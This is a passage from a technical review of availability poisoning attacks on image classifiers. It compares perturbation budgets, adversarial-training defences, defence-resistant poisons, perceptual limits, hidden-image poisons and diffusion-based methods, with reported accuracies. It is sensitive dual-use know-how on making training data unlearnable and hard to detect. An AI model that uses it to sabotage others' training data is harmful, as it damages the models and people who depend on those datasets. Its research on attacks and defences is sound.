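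The choice of targets may also have made the task easier. The researchers chose as each class's target the class three places along ImageNet's list, which tends to group related categories, so many dog images were probably pushed towards another breed. This should need less of the budget than pushing them towards an unrelated class, such as teapots. Crafting the poison again with unrelated targets would test this.

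### Gradient alignment

The earlier poison of the same group covers a wider range of budgets. It is an availability poison but not an adversarial one in the strict sense, because it doesn't try to make the crafting model misclassify the altered images. Fowl and colleagues instead chose perturbations that would steer the victim's weights. They minimized

$$\mathcal{A}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta L'(S;\theta),\; \nabla_\theta L(S+\delta;\theta)\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta L'(S;\theta)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L(S+\delta;\theta)\|}.$$

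$L$ is the ordinary training loss on the poisoned images. $L'$ is a reversed loss on the clean images $S$, so it is low when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When $\mathcal{A}$ is close to zero, a training step on the poisoned data changes the weights in nearly the same direction as a step that teaches the network to misclassify clean images.

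With this poison, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 68.15% accuracy at 4/255, 55.34% at 8/255 and 43.14% at 16/255, against 93.16% on clean data. Each doubling of the budget lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 kept about 66% of the damage, and halving it from 16/255 to 8/255 kept 76%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from a clean 65.70% to 37.58% at 8/255 and 27.49% at 16/255, so halving the budget kept 74% of the damage. The untargeted adversarial poison keeps similar shares of its damage, but this poison is much weaker. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it does slightly less damage at 16/255 than the untargeted adversarial poison does at 4/255.

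The victim's training routine can matter as much as the budget. The same paper reports three accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on the alignment poison at 8/255: 36.83% when the poisoner knew the training procedure, 55.34% with an independent training script, and 44.82% as the baseline for a set of defences. This spread of 18.5 points is larger than the damage lost by halving the budget. A difference of a few points between budgets therefore means little unless the researchers trained all the victims the same way.

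### Budgets below 4/255

At 1/255, each stored colour value can change by at most one step, and even a suspicious viewer would have trouble seeing the result. But in their budget comparison, Fowl and colleagues tested no budget below 4/255. They also limited only the largest single change, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage the poison would do under a limit on the Euclidean norm, which would let a poisoner concentrate the change in a few places.

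Applying the ResNet-18 shares from CIFAR-10 a second time gives a rough guess for 2/255. A ResNet-18 would reach about 61% accuracy with the untargeted poison and 37% with the class-targeted one. The real figures would probably be higher, because the floor on accuracy made the loss of damage from the first halving look smaller and would not do the same for the second.

Cai and colleagues did test 2/255, but with FUSE, a class-wise poison whose generator learns to lower the training loss. Their ResNet-18 results without any filtering were:

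| Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 11.00% | 1.59% | 11.31% |
| 4/255 | 10.43% | 1.27% | 10.33% |
| 8/255 | 9.41% | 1.10% | 8.11% |
| 16/255 | 9.36% | 0.99% | 7.98% |
| 32/255 | 8.53% | 0.71% | 5.96% |

By the same measure as before, cutting the budget from 8/255 to 2/255 preserves 98% of the damage on CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues still describe a trade-off between strength and image quality, but on these numbers, choosing the smallest budget reduces the damage very little.

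The result shows that a budget of 2/255 is enough to ruin a training set, but it doesn't replace a test of an adversarial poison. FUSE only has to mark each class with a pattern that is easier to learn than the picture. To measure how little change this takes, Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images carrying a sample-wise error-minimizing poison and recorded how many training images it could fit. It fitted 46.53% without poison, 76.63% with a budget of 1/255, 93.15% with 2/255 and 99.87% with 4/255. An adversarial poison has to add features of another class that are strong enough to compete with the real ones, which is harder.

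A poisoner who controls only part of the data has to use a larger budget. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents a poison for this situation. It did only limited damage at 8/255 and 16/255 but worked well at 25/255, provided the poisoner altered at least 40% of the images. A perturbation that uses all of a 25/255 budget has a PSNR of about 20 dB, far below the usual 30 dB rule of thumb.

### Adversarial training and the defence radius

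A smaller budget has a second cost, because it makes the poison easier to undo. In adversarial training, the victim looks for the worst small change to each training image and trains on the changed version:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \rho} L(F(x_i+\delta_i+r;\theta),\,y_i).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the poison and $r$ is the victim's own perturbation, which can be as large as the defence radius ρ. Adversarial training and training on an adversarial poison both use adversarial examples. The network can memorize the poison because it stays fixed, but in adversarial training the victim recomputes $r$ at every step, so the network has to classify a whole neighbourhood of each image correctly.

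If ρ is at least as large as the poison's budget ε, that neighbourhood includes the clean original, because the victim could choose $r = -\delta_i$ and remove the poison completely. The loss on the clean image can then be no higher than the worst loss in the neighbourhood:

$$L(F(x_i;\theta),\,y_i) \;\le\; \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \rho} L(F(x_i+\delta_i+r;\theta),\,y_i).$$

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this for data distributions. Adversarial training on poisoned data lowers an upper bound on the error for clean data, whatever the kind of poison. The bound is only useful if training makes it small, which is difficult with a large radius.

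Experiments agree with the theory. In 2021, adversarial training restored the accuracy of models trained on the class-targeted poison to 83.01%, and Zhu, Yu and Gao found that it raised accuracy on an adversarial poison from 7.19% to 84.75%. Most of the remaining gap to 94% comes from adversarial training itself, since Cai and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached only 84.99% on clean data.

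In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues compared clean and poisoned data under the same defence, with both the radius and the poison budget at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial poison of 2021 lowered clean test accuracy from 82.17% to 77.35%. A variant crafted with a slightly robust model lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on SVHN and 4 points on CIFAR-100, but did not lower it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Under this defence, the poison does only a small fraction of the harm it does to an undefended victim.

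The victim may not need an adversarial training radius that covers the whole poison budget. In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 with several radii against poisons with a budget of 8/255. They tested several poisons, including REM, a loss-minimizing poison from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) that is meant to withstand adversarial training, and a newer poison of their own with the same aim.

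| Defence radius | Clean data | Class-targeted adversarial | Error-minimizing | REM | Poison of Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 94.66% | 22.51% | 13.20% | 22.93% | 12.71% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 92.16% | 22.08% | 30.00% | 14.71% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 90.53% | 71.43% | 30.04% | 15.38% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 89.55% | 87.71% | 31.75% | 15.51% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.02% | 88.62% | 48.16% | 23.12% |

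With a defence radius of 1/255, an eighth of the poison's budget, the victim of the adversarial poison came within two points of the accuracy of a network trained the same way on clean data. The gap was also within two points on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. However, this copy of the poison was weak, reducing accuracy only to 22.51% without a defence, compared with the 7.25% reported in 2021. A stronger version might be harder to defend against.

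If the result holds in general, it removes much of the accuracy loss that would deter a victim from using adversarial training as a precaution. With a radius of 1/255, the defence lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, but by about 4.4 points on the other two datasets. Adversarial training still requires extra computation. Zhu, Yu and Gao needed about 270 minutes on one graphics card to run it on CIFAR-10, more than three times as long as a defence of their own took.

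Small budgets also help a victim who cleans the images before training. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) describes AVATAR, which removes the perturbations using a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. In one experiment, the researchers protected four classes of CIFAR-10 with budgets between 4 and 32 steps, and AVATAR worked less well as the budget grew. They conclude that resisting AVATAR requires larger perturbations, which make the images less useful for their ordinary purpose.

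### Why adversarial poisons are easy to undo

Tao and colleagues (2022) present a simple model that helps explain this weakness. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature with mean $y$, and many weak features with mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. The weak features represent the non-robust features in real images.

An adversarial poison shifts every feature by ε against the label, so the weak features now have mean $(\eta-\varepsilon)y$. If ε is larger than η, their sign flips, and an ordinary classifier gives them weights of the wrong sign. An adversarially trained classifier has to allow for a further shift of up to ρ in each feature. When $|\eta-\varepsilon| \le \rho$, such a shift can cancel the weak features, so the best linear classifier gives them no weight. It relies on the strong feature, whose mean of $(1-\varepsilon)y$ is too large to cancel.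 With ρ = ε, this defense works whenever $\eta/2 \le \varepsilon < 1/2$, which is the condition in the paper's theorem.

A loss-minimizing poison shifts the features towards the label instead, which gives the weak ones a mean of $(\eta+\varepsilon)y$. To cancel them, the victim needs a radius of $\varepsilon+\eta$, slightly more than the poison's budget. A radius of $\varepsilon-\eta$ is enough against the adversarial poison, because that poison has to use part of its budget to overcome the feature's true direction. This is consistent with the order in which the two kinds failed on CIFAR-10, but the model does not predict that a radius as small as 1/255 would be enough.

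A victim who wants a model that also resists attacks after training needs a larger defence radius. Tao and colleagues proved that a radius of 2ε is enough to resist changes of size ε, whatever the poison. In their experiments, a loss-minimizing poison at 8/255 raised clean accuracy under adversarial training to 88.07%, but lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 50.63% to 37.61%. A defence radius of 14/255 brought accuracy under attack back to 52.92%. The adversarial poison barely changed accuracy under attack, which was 49.95% at the ordinary radius.

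### How far a poison must exceed the defence

Zhu, Yu and Gao asked how large a budget guarantees that some poison can survive adversarial training with a given radius ρ. Their "adversarial training set" contains every poisoned image and every version of it within that radius. They argue that if a linear classifier can separate this set by class, the victim will behave much like that classifier and do badly on clean images.

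Their best-known bound is a factor of four. For a dataset of $N$ images with $d$ colour values each and $C$ classes, a class-wise poison with budget 4ρ can make the adversarial training set linearly separable, provided that

$$e^{-d\rho^2/8} + e^{-d/50} \le \frac{1}{2NC}.$$

In one experiment, a sample-wise error-minimizing poison at 8/255 held accuracy to 10.13% against a radius of 2/255, but accuracy rose to 69.92% at a radius of 4/255 and peaked at 76.53% at 6/255. These results fit a rule that the poison budget must be four times the radius, but they don't follow from the theorem. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values, 50,000 images and ten classes, the theorem's condition requires a radius of at least 48/255 and a poison budget above 190/255. Even for the whole of ImageNet at 224 × 224, the radius would have to be about 9/255 and the budget about 35/255. The bound shows that a robust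 poison can exist in principle at budgets too large to hide.

Another of their theorems replaces the factor with a fixed gap between the poison's budget and the victim's radius. If a pattern of ±ε for each class already makes the dataset linearly separable, the poisoner can increase the magnitude of every value in it by ρ. A victim training with radius ρ can then remove only the added part, so a poison with budget ε + ρ survives. On CIFAR-10, random class patterns at 8/255 let a linear network classify 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. A budget of 16/255 should therefore be about enough to withstand a radius of 8/255, and Zhu, Yu and Gao cite an experiment in which adversarial training at 8/255 failed against a poison of that size. The gap their proof requires shrinks as images get larger, roughly as $\sqrt{\log(NC)/d}$, so the poisoner needs less budget beyond the radius for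 large photographs.

These guarantees apply to class-wise patterns, not adversarial poisons. The experiments don't fit a single ratio of budget to radius either. Against a radius of 2/255, the error-minimizing poison at 8/255 held accuracy to 10.13% in Zhu, Yu and Gao's test but allowed 71.43% in the test by Fang and colleagues. Much of the difference may be because Zhu, Yu and Gao deliberately left out the random crops and flips that victims normally apply to training images.

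### Poisons built to resist the defence

REM takes the victim's defence into account while it computes the perturbation. It looks for the change that gives the lowest loss even after an opponent has added the worst perturbation within an assumed radius:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \rho} L(F(x_i+\delta_i+r;\theta),\,y_i).$$

Liu and colleagues describe REM as an error-minimizing poison with an adversarially trained crafting model. Fang and colleagues dispute that this model is robust. They argue that because ρ is smaller than ε, the model trains on nearly the same easy images as in the ordinary error-minimizing method and learns the same brittle features. Their method first computes the poison, then trains the crafting model adversarially on the result. It also pushes the model's predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

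As the earlier table shows, this method limited a ResNet-18 to 23.12% accuracy at a radius of 4/255, compared with 48.16% for REM. The protection depends on the victim's architecture, though. At the same radius, a DenseNet-121 reached 72.42% on CIFAR-10 and 52.25% on CIFAR-100, where training on clean data gave 53.73%.

In their 2026 work on mutual information, Zhu and colleagues observe that REM and a related poison, SEM, work only while the defence radius is less than half the poison's budget. A poisoner who cuts the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 would be protected only against radii below 2/255. Another poison, EntF, works only against large radii. In tests by Fang and colleagues, it had almost no effect at any radius up to 4/255. Zhu and colleagues report that their own poison, MI-UE, gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared at radii of 2/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and matched SEM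 at 4/255.

Some claims that a poison resists adversarial training depend on the baseline used. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its poison, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original images, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, by about ten points in Cai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, so the poison itself may account for only about half of the gap.

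In the most extreme result, from Cai and colleagues, victims reached only 10.80% accuracy on FUSE after adversarial training, against 84.80% on the error-minimizing poison. If the defence radius was 8/255 or more, the inequality above allows such a failure only if the network also did very badly on the perturbed versions of its own training images, which the victim would notice during training. With a smaller radius, the inequality doesn't rule out the failure even if the network did well on those images, but the victim could respond by enlarging the radius.

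## What happens when a perceptual measure replaces the norm budget?

A poisoner could limit the perceived difference, as measured by a score such as LPIPS, instead of how far each colour value can move. In principle, this allows large changes where nobody would notice them and only small ones elsewhere. The evidence so far is discouraging for adversarial poisons. In the closest test, victim models still reached 80% to 87% accuracy. The methods that combine good concealment with heavy damage do not work by maximizing the loss of a trained model.

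### A limit or a penalty

Let $d$ be a perceptual distance between the original image and the altered one. A poisoner can keep this distance below a limit τ:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(F(x+\delta;\theta^{*}),\,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)\le\tau.$$

Or the poisoner can drop the limit and subtract a penalty from the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(F(x+\delta;\theta^{*}),\,y) - \lambda\, d(x,\,x+\delta).$$

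A limit sets the maximum perceptual distance for every image in advance. A penalty instead uses a weight λ to balance damage against visibility, so the distance varies from image to image and the poisoner has to find a suitable weight by trial.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, developed attacks of both kinds against finished classifiers. They measured distance with a simplified LPIPS,

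$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a long list of a network's rescaled features for the image $x$. This version leaves out the weights fitted to human judgements and takes a square root, so its limits are on a different scale from the LPIPS scores in most quality tables.

An LPIPS limit is much harder to enforce than a norm budget. Under a norm budget, the projection step in projected gradient descent only clips each colour value to its own range, regardless of the other pixels. Under an LPIPS limit, how much one pixel can change depends on the changes to all the others, because the filters in LPIPS's network combine neighbouring pixels and its later layers combine whole regions. No simple formula gives the nearest permitted image, and the permitted images don't form a convex set, so an image halfway between two of them may break the limit.

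Even the step before the projection is difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the loss and the features with straight-line approximations around the current image. They then look for the step that raises the loss most while moving the features by at most η:

$$\max_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta, \qquad \delta^{*}=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g}{\|(J^{+})^{\top}g\|_2}.$$

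Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $J$ is the matrix of each feature's response to each colour value, and $J^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse. Multiplying by $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}$ shortens the step in directions that change the LPIPS features strongly and lengthens it in directions that barely affect them. For a 224 × 224 photograph, $J^{\top}J$ has about 23 billion entries and would take about 90 gigabytes to store. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs its product with a vector. They also approximate the projection with a technique based on Newton's method.

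Their other attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty that starts at the limit:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(F(\tilde{x}),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde{x})-\epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero while the image stays within the limit ε and grows in proportion to any excess. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial example inside the limit, and it doesn't need a projection after every step. Avoiding those projections would matter to a poisoner, since 250 steps on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images is 12.5 million in total.

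### LPIPS in attacks on finished systems

Attacks with a perceptual limit work very well against classifiers that are already trained. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPA to reduce the most robust model they studied to 2.4% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet. They also asked online workers how perceptible seven types of adversarial change were, and LPIPS correlated well with the answers across all seven.

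The same paper proposes a defence, perceptual adversarial training, which recomputes a perceptual attack at every training step, as ordinary adversarial training does with pixel changes. The resulting network kept 32.5% accuracy when an attacker could choose among five kinds of change, including warps and recolouring, compared with 0.5% or 12.3% for ordinary adversarial training, depending on the norm. A victim could train on suspect data in this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this on poisoned data. The earlier argument about the defence radius would still hold, because LPIPS distance is the same in both directions. If the poisoned image lies within ε of the original, the victim's search region around the poisoned image contains the original.

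Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, used a penalty to protect people from face recognition. A recognition system compares a new photograph with a gallery of named ones and looks for the closest match among their features. LowKey alters the gallery photographs before their owners post them. In outline, it solves

$$\max_{x'}\; D(x,x')-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x'),$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered face has moved from the original in the feature spaces of four recognition networks. It counts the altered face twice, once as it is and once after a slight blur.

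One test used LowKey to protect photographs of 100 of 530 people. Amazon's recognition service ranked the right person first for 0.6% of new photographs of the protected people, down from 93.7% without protection. For Microsoft's service, the rate fell from 90.5% to 0.1%.

These figures are not evidence that the altered photographs spoiled training. Amazon's service apparently compares photographs without training on them. Microsoft's updates its model on the uploaded gallery, which is closer to a poisoning test, but it also matches photographs against that altered gallery. The 0.1% could therefore be due to damage to the model or to the gallery it matches against.

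Neither group trained a classifier on a fixed set of images altered under an LPIPS limit or penalty and then measured its accuracy on clean images. Adversarial availability poisons bounded by LPIPS or SSIM remain untested in this line of work. Nightshade, a tool for artists, keeps its changes below an LPIPS limit and interferes with training. But it trains text-to-image generators to draw the wrong thing for a chosen prompt, so its success is weak evidence about classifiers.

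An LPIPS limit is also an imperfect guarantee of concealment. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, collected 12,227 cases in which every viewer had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. They then perturbed the closer image slightly until a metric ranked it as more distant. Every metric they studied was vulnerable, and in one example a root-mean-square change of only 2.1 reversed the LPIPS ranking.

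In these attacks, the metric gives too high a distance to a change that people can't see. The opposite error matters more to a poisoner, because crafting under an LPIPS limit favours changes that the metric scores too low, and some of those may be visible. Ghildyal and Liu's experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Recolouring and warping as poisons

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues came closest to running the missing test. They made three "functional" poisons, which raise a trained model's loss but have no ordinary norm budget. Instead, functional attacks restrict the kind of change and use other distance measures to keep the picture similar to the original.

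The first ingredient, ReColorAdv, maps each colour in an image to a new colour and adjusts the mapping to raise the loss. Pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, so all the grass of one green may turn slightly bluer, but a plain wall can't become grainy. A colour shift could exceed 8 steps out of 255 and still look like the result of a different camera setting.

StAdv, the second ingredient, moves the content of the picture and leaves its palette alone. It gives every pixel a small displacement $(\Delta u,\Delta v)$ and reads the new colour from the displaced position in the original:

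$$\tilde{x}(u,v)=x(u+\Delta u,\;v+\Delta v).$$

If a displaced position falls between pixels, the attack blends the nearest ones. A displacement of a tenth of a pixel at a sharp edge between black and white can change a colour value by about 25 steps, three times the usual budget, yet the edge looks almost the same. The same displacement has no effect on a plain surface.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried recolouring alone, recolouring with warps, and recolouring with warps and an ordinary pixel perturbation. They ran each attack for 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images. They also showed these images to four networks of different designs that they had already trained on clean data. The table compares the functional poisons with three others from the same study.

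| Poison (CIFAR-10) | Images that fool trained networks, average | Range over four networks | Victim's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 59.64% | 39–95% | 86.93% |
| Recolouring and warps | 84.52% | 73–100% | 83.37% |
| Recolouring, warps and pixel perturbation | 91.13% | 84–100% | 80.00% |
| Class-targeted, 250 PGD steps | 91.70% | 85–96% | 8.15% |
| Class-targeted, 100 steps with momentum | 41.46% | 23–53% | 14.58% |
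| Class-wise random noise (synthetic) | 12.14% | 6–24% | 11.64% |

The three-part functional poison and the 250-step PGD poison fool trained networks almost equally often, yet a network trained on the functional poison classifies 80% of clean images correctly, compared with only 8% for one trained on the PGD poison. Early stopping does not explain this difference, because peak accuracy was less than half a point above final accuracy for all three functional poisons.

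### Why fooling a network and spoiling its training come apart

An altered image only has to cross a trained network's decision boundary to fool it. Weakening the evidence for the right class can be enough, and each image can cross the boundary in a different way. To spoil the training of a new network, the alterations must leave a pattern that recurs across the images of a class, is easy for the network to learn, and misleads it on clean images.

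Recolouring may fail on all these counts. Suppose the attack makes one cat redder and another greener because those shifts happen to confuse the crafting model. A new network trained on thousands of cats in slightly wrong colours, all correctly labelled, can learn to rely less on colour. The poison would then act like data augmentation, the random changes that practitioners make to training images to help a network generalize better.

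Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test this explanation. The relabelling experiment that Fowl and colleagues ran on their own poison would be a good check. If recoloured images carried strong features of the wrong class, a network trained on them labelled as that class should do well on clean data.

Class-wise random noise is the reverse case. It rarely causes a trained network to misclassify an image, because the network did not learn to use the noise in training. But every image of a class carries the same noise, so a new network trained on these images can predict the label from the noise and learns little else.

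The 80.00% for the three-part poison is harder to explain, since a pixel perturbation alone can be very damaging. Perhaps all three parts help fool the crafting model, so the pixel part carries fewer features of another class than it would alone. The loss could also be responsible. Fowl and colleagues' poison was much weaker when they crafted it with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't name the loss they used for their functional attacks.

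Other conditions are uncontrolled too. The paper gives no limits for the recolouring, the warps or the added pixel perturbation, and no perceptual distances for the finished images, so it is unclear how visible these poisons were or whether stronger recolouring would have done more harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe their PGD and momentum poisons as targeted but don't say whether the functional ones were. They also used only one dataset and one victim architecture. The number of steps and the crafting model are less likely to explain the gap, because the 100-step momentum poison also came from a ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy to 14.58%.

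Neither ReColorAdv nor StAdv uses LPIPS. The result is evidence against recolouring and warping as poisons, but an LPIPS limit would also permit ordinary pixel changes, and a class-targeted poison made under that limit might be strong. Testing this would require repeating the standard experiment with the same crafting model, targets and number of steps, and changing only the constraint.

### Hiding one picture inside another

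Some researchers train a neural network to hide the change, penalizing visible differences during training. Meng and colleagues do this in Deep Hiding, whose poisoned ImageNet photographs had a slightly higher PSNR than those made with the adversarial poison.

To make the pictures they will hide, Meng and colleagues first group a large set of captions by meaning and pick one caption from each of the most distinct groups, so that each class has its own. An image generator then draws pictures from each class's caption, guided by a fixed outline. The pictures for a class therefore share a shape, such as a desk, but can differ in texture.

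A wavelet transform splits both the training image and the hidden picture into a coarse version and several bands of fine detail. Each wavelet coefficient belongs to a particular place in the picture, unlike a DCT coefficient. An invertible network then mixes the two sets of bands, block by block. Each block adds a function of the hidden picture's bands to those of the training image, and running the network backwards subtracts it. The inverse wavelet transform turns the result into the poisoned image $\tilde{x}$.

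The training loss of the hiding network has four terms:

$$\max\big(\mathrm{MSE}(\tilde{x},x),\,\epsilon^2\big)+\omega_1 L_{\text{low}}+\omega_2 L_{\text{reveal}}+\omega_3 L_{\text{conc}}.$$

The MSE term stays constant until the average squared change exceeds $\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon = 8/255$. $L_{\text{low}}$ penalizes changes to the coarse band, which pushes the perturbation into fine detail, where Meng and colleagues expect it to be harder to detect. $L_{\text{reveal}}$ is small when the backward pass recovers the hidden picture. $L_{\text{conc}}$ makes the perturbations within a class resemble one another in the features of a pretrained network.

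None of these terms contains a classification loss, so Deep Hiding neither maximizes nor minimizes a classifier's error. It still uses a norm budget, because Meng and colleagues clip every finished perturbation to 8/255.

With one hidden picture per class, a ResNet-18 reached 10.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.22% on CIFAR-100 and 2.42% on the ImageNet subset. With a separate hidden picture for each image, accuracy was 12.93%, 7.81% and 2.70%. With the researchers' reproduction of the class-targeted adversarial poison, it was 25.90%, 14.00% and 7.96%.

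In the ablations, a hiding network trained on the MSE term alone left the victim at 94.69% accuracy, the same as on clean data, because the network could minimize that term by hiding almost nothing. Hiding a different, unrelated picture in each image also did little damage, and the victim reached 94.38%. The harm evidently requires hidden content that is similar within a class, which a new network can use as a label.

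The penalty on the coarse band weakens the poison only slightly by comparison. Increasing its weight tenfold raised accuracy from 10.08% to 12.14%, and cutting it a hundredfold gave 10.29%. Meng and colleagues report no PSNR for these variants, so how much the penalty helps hide the poison is unknown.

They also tested what happens without the clip, when only the hiding network controls the size of the change. The adversarial training in this table used a radius of 8/255.

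| Deep Hiding | Clip at 8/255 | PSNR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sample-wise | yes | 33.52 dB | 12.93% | 83.44% |
| CIFAR-10, sample-wise | no | 31.63 dB | 15.36% | 38.31% |
| CIFAR-10, class-wise | yes | 33.55 dB | 10.08% | 82.21% |
| CIFAR-10, class-wise | no | 31.76 dB | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100, class-wise | yes | 33.69 dB | 1.22% | 56.91% |
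| CIFAR-100, class-wise | no | 31.26 dB | 1.47% | 1.39% |

Removing the clip hardly affects a victim who trains normally, but it can defeat adversarial training completely because some colour values then move by more than 8 steps, which puts the clean original outside the defence radius.

The visual drawback on CIFAR-10 is that the typical change grows from about 5.4 to 6.6 steps. Meng and colleagues argue that the images remain inconspicuous because the larger changes fall where people are less likely to see them, but they do not test this.

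Meng and colleagues tried one error-maximizing method of this type, AdvINN, which attacks trained classifiers and uses an invertible network to make its adversarial changes subtle. When they used it to poison CIFAR-10, a network trained on the poisoned data still reached 85.21% accuracy. They attributed this to a pattern too closely tied to the clean image. The result resembles the failure of the functional poisons, but the comparison is weaker because they don't report how often their AdvINN images fooled a trained network, so the attack itself may have been weak.

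### Adding similarity to the training objective

FUSE, the class-wise error-minimizing poison, keeps the clip at 8/255 and adds SSIM to the loss that trains its perturbation generator. Cai and colleagues split the clean and poisoned images into low and high frequencies and compute a similarity score for each band $b$:

$$s_b=\cos\big(\phi(x_b),\phi(\tilde{x}_b)\big)+\mathrm{SSIM}(x_b,\tilde{x}_b).$$

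Here $\phi$ gives the features of the crafting model. The loss includes the squared difference between $s_{\text{high}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$, with $s_{\text{low}}$ held fixed. The generator thus learns to preserve fine detail about as well as coarse structure, which is a weaker requirement than maximizing SSIM.

Without the SSIM term, LPIPS on CIFAR-10 worsened from 0.0163 to 0.0374, SSIM fell from 0.9923 to 0.9707, and PSNR fell from 39.35 to 37.17 dB. The typical change also grew from 3.3 to 4.8 steps, so much of the SSIM term's benefit may come from making the perturbation smaller rather than placing it better.

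Cai and colleagues give no accuracy for this reduced version, but they report that removing the whole module containing the SSIM term raised the victim's accuracy from 9.41% to 11.50%. There is no sign that the term makes the poison less damaging, although other parts of the module could be hiding a small reduction in damage.

Optimizing a simple measure of pixel error can also improve a poison's appearance without weakening it. IRP, from *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, has no norm budget and uses no crafting model. It applies CUDA's random filter to each class, then fits a second filter to restore the original pixels with as little squared error as possible. The restoration is imperfect, and the remaining distortion is the poison. On 100 ImageNet classes, IRP lowered accuracy to 1.98%, compared with 6.10% for CUDA, and its images were closer to the originals.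 The paper used LPIPS only to score the finished images.

### Changing what the picture shows

Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, moved the limit out of pixel space altogether. Their method relies on a diffusion autoencoder, a network that describes an image with two codes and can rebuild the image from them. A semantic code of 512 numbers captures overall attributes such as lighting and tone, and a second code $x_T$ stores the fine detail. DiffUE alters only the semantic code:

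$$\min_{z}\; L\big(F(G(E(x)+z,\;x_T);\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z\|\le\rho.$$

$E$ produces the semantic code, $G$ rebuilds the image, and $z$ is the alteration. The minimum makes this an error-minimizing poison. A poisoner could use the same autoencoder to raise the loss instead, but Meerza and colleagues don't test that.

A limit on changes to the code doesn't correspond to a fixed limit on pixel changes. The researchers therefore changed 50 of the 512 numbers in each image's code, for 2,000 images per dataset, and chose limits that kept the largest pixel change to 4/255.

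The ordinary error-minimizing poison reduced accuracy to 11.98% on CIFAR-10 and 1.89% on the ImageNet subset. DiffUE was about as effective, reducing it to 10.79% and 2.11%. Adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 raised accuracy on the ImageNet subset to 67.86% against the ordinary poison but only to 17.20% against DiffUE.

A possible reason is that DiffUE changed the images by more than the supposed maximum of 4 steps. Its reported PSNR on ImageNet was 32.9 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 5.8 steps. The crafting procedure may have altered more of the code than the calibration did, or the autoencoder may have added errors of its own. In either case, a defence radius of 4/255 would not reach the clean original. The table also lists a PSNR of 29.1 dB for the ordinary poison, which is impossible if that poison stayed within its budget of 8/255. These scores are reliable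 only for comparisons within the paper, where DiffUE had both the higher PSNR and the higher SSIM (0.781 against 0.682).

The paper's user study is more informative. Meerza and colleagues recruited 56 photographers, digital artists and content creators and showed each 20 sets of pictures. Each set contained the original and four poisoned versions, with the pixel-based poisons at 4/255. SEM is another error-minimizing poison.

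| Version | Naturalness (1–5) | Visible artefacts (1–5, lower is better) | Judged usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 1.10 | 98.5% |
| DiffUE | 4.65 | 1.22 | 98.5% |
| Error-minimizing | 3.76 | 3.97 | 56.5% |
| REM | 2.91 | 4.23 | 19.2% |
| SEM | 3.11 | 3.31 | 61.5% |

Participants accepted DiffUE's images as often as the originals, despite an SSIM far below researchers' usual rule of thumb of 0.95. But they were rating naturalness and usability, not trying to pick out the altered picture. A portrait in slightly warmer light can still look like a good photograph even if it plainly differs from the original.

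Fowl and colleagues called a budget of 4/255 "almost imperceptible", but participants who rated the pixel-based poisons judged the error-minimizing images unusable in more than 40% of cases at that budget. The participants were practised viewers and had the original in the same set, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. An adversarial poison might also look different from an error-minimizing one.

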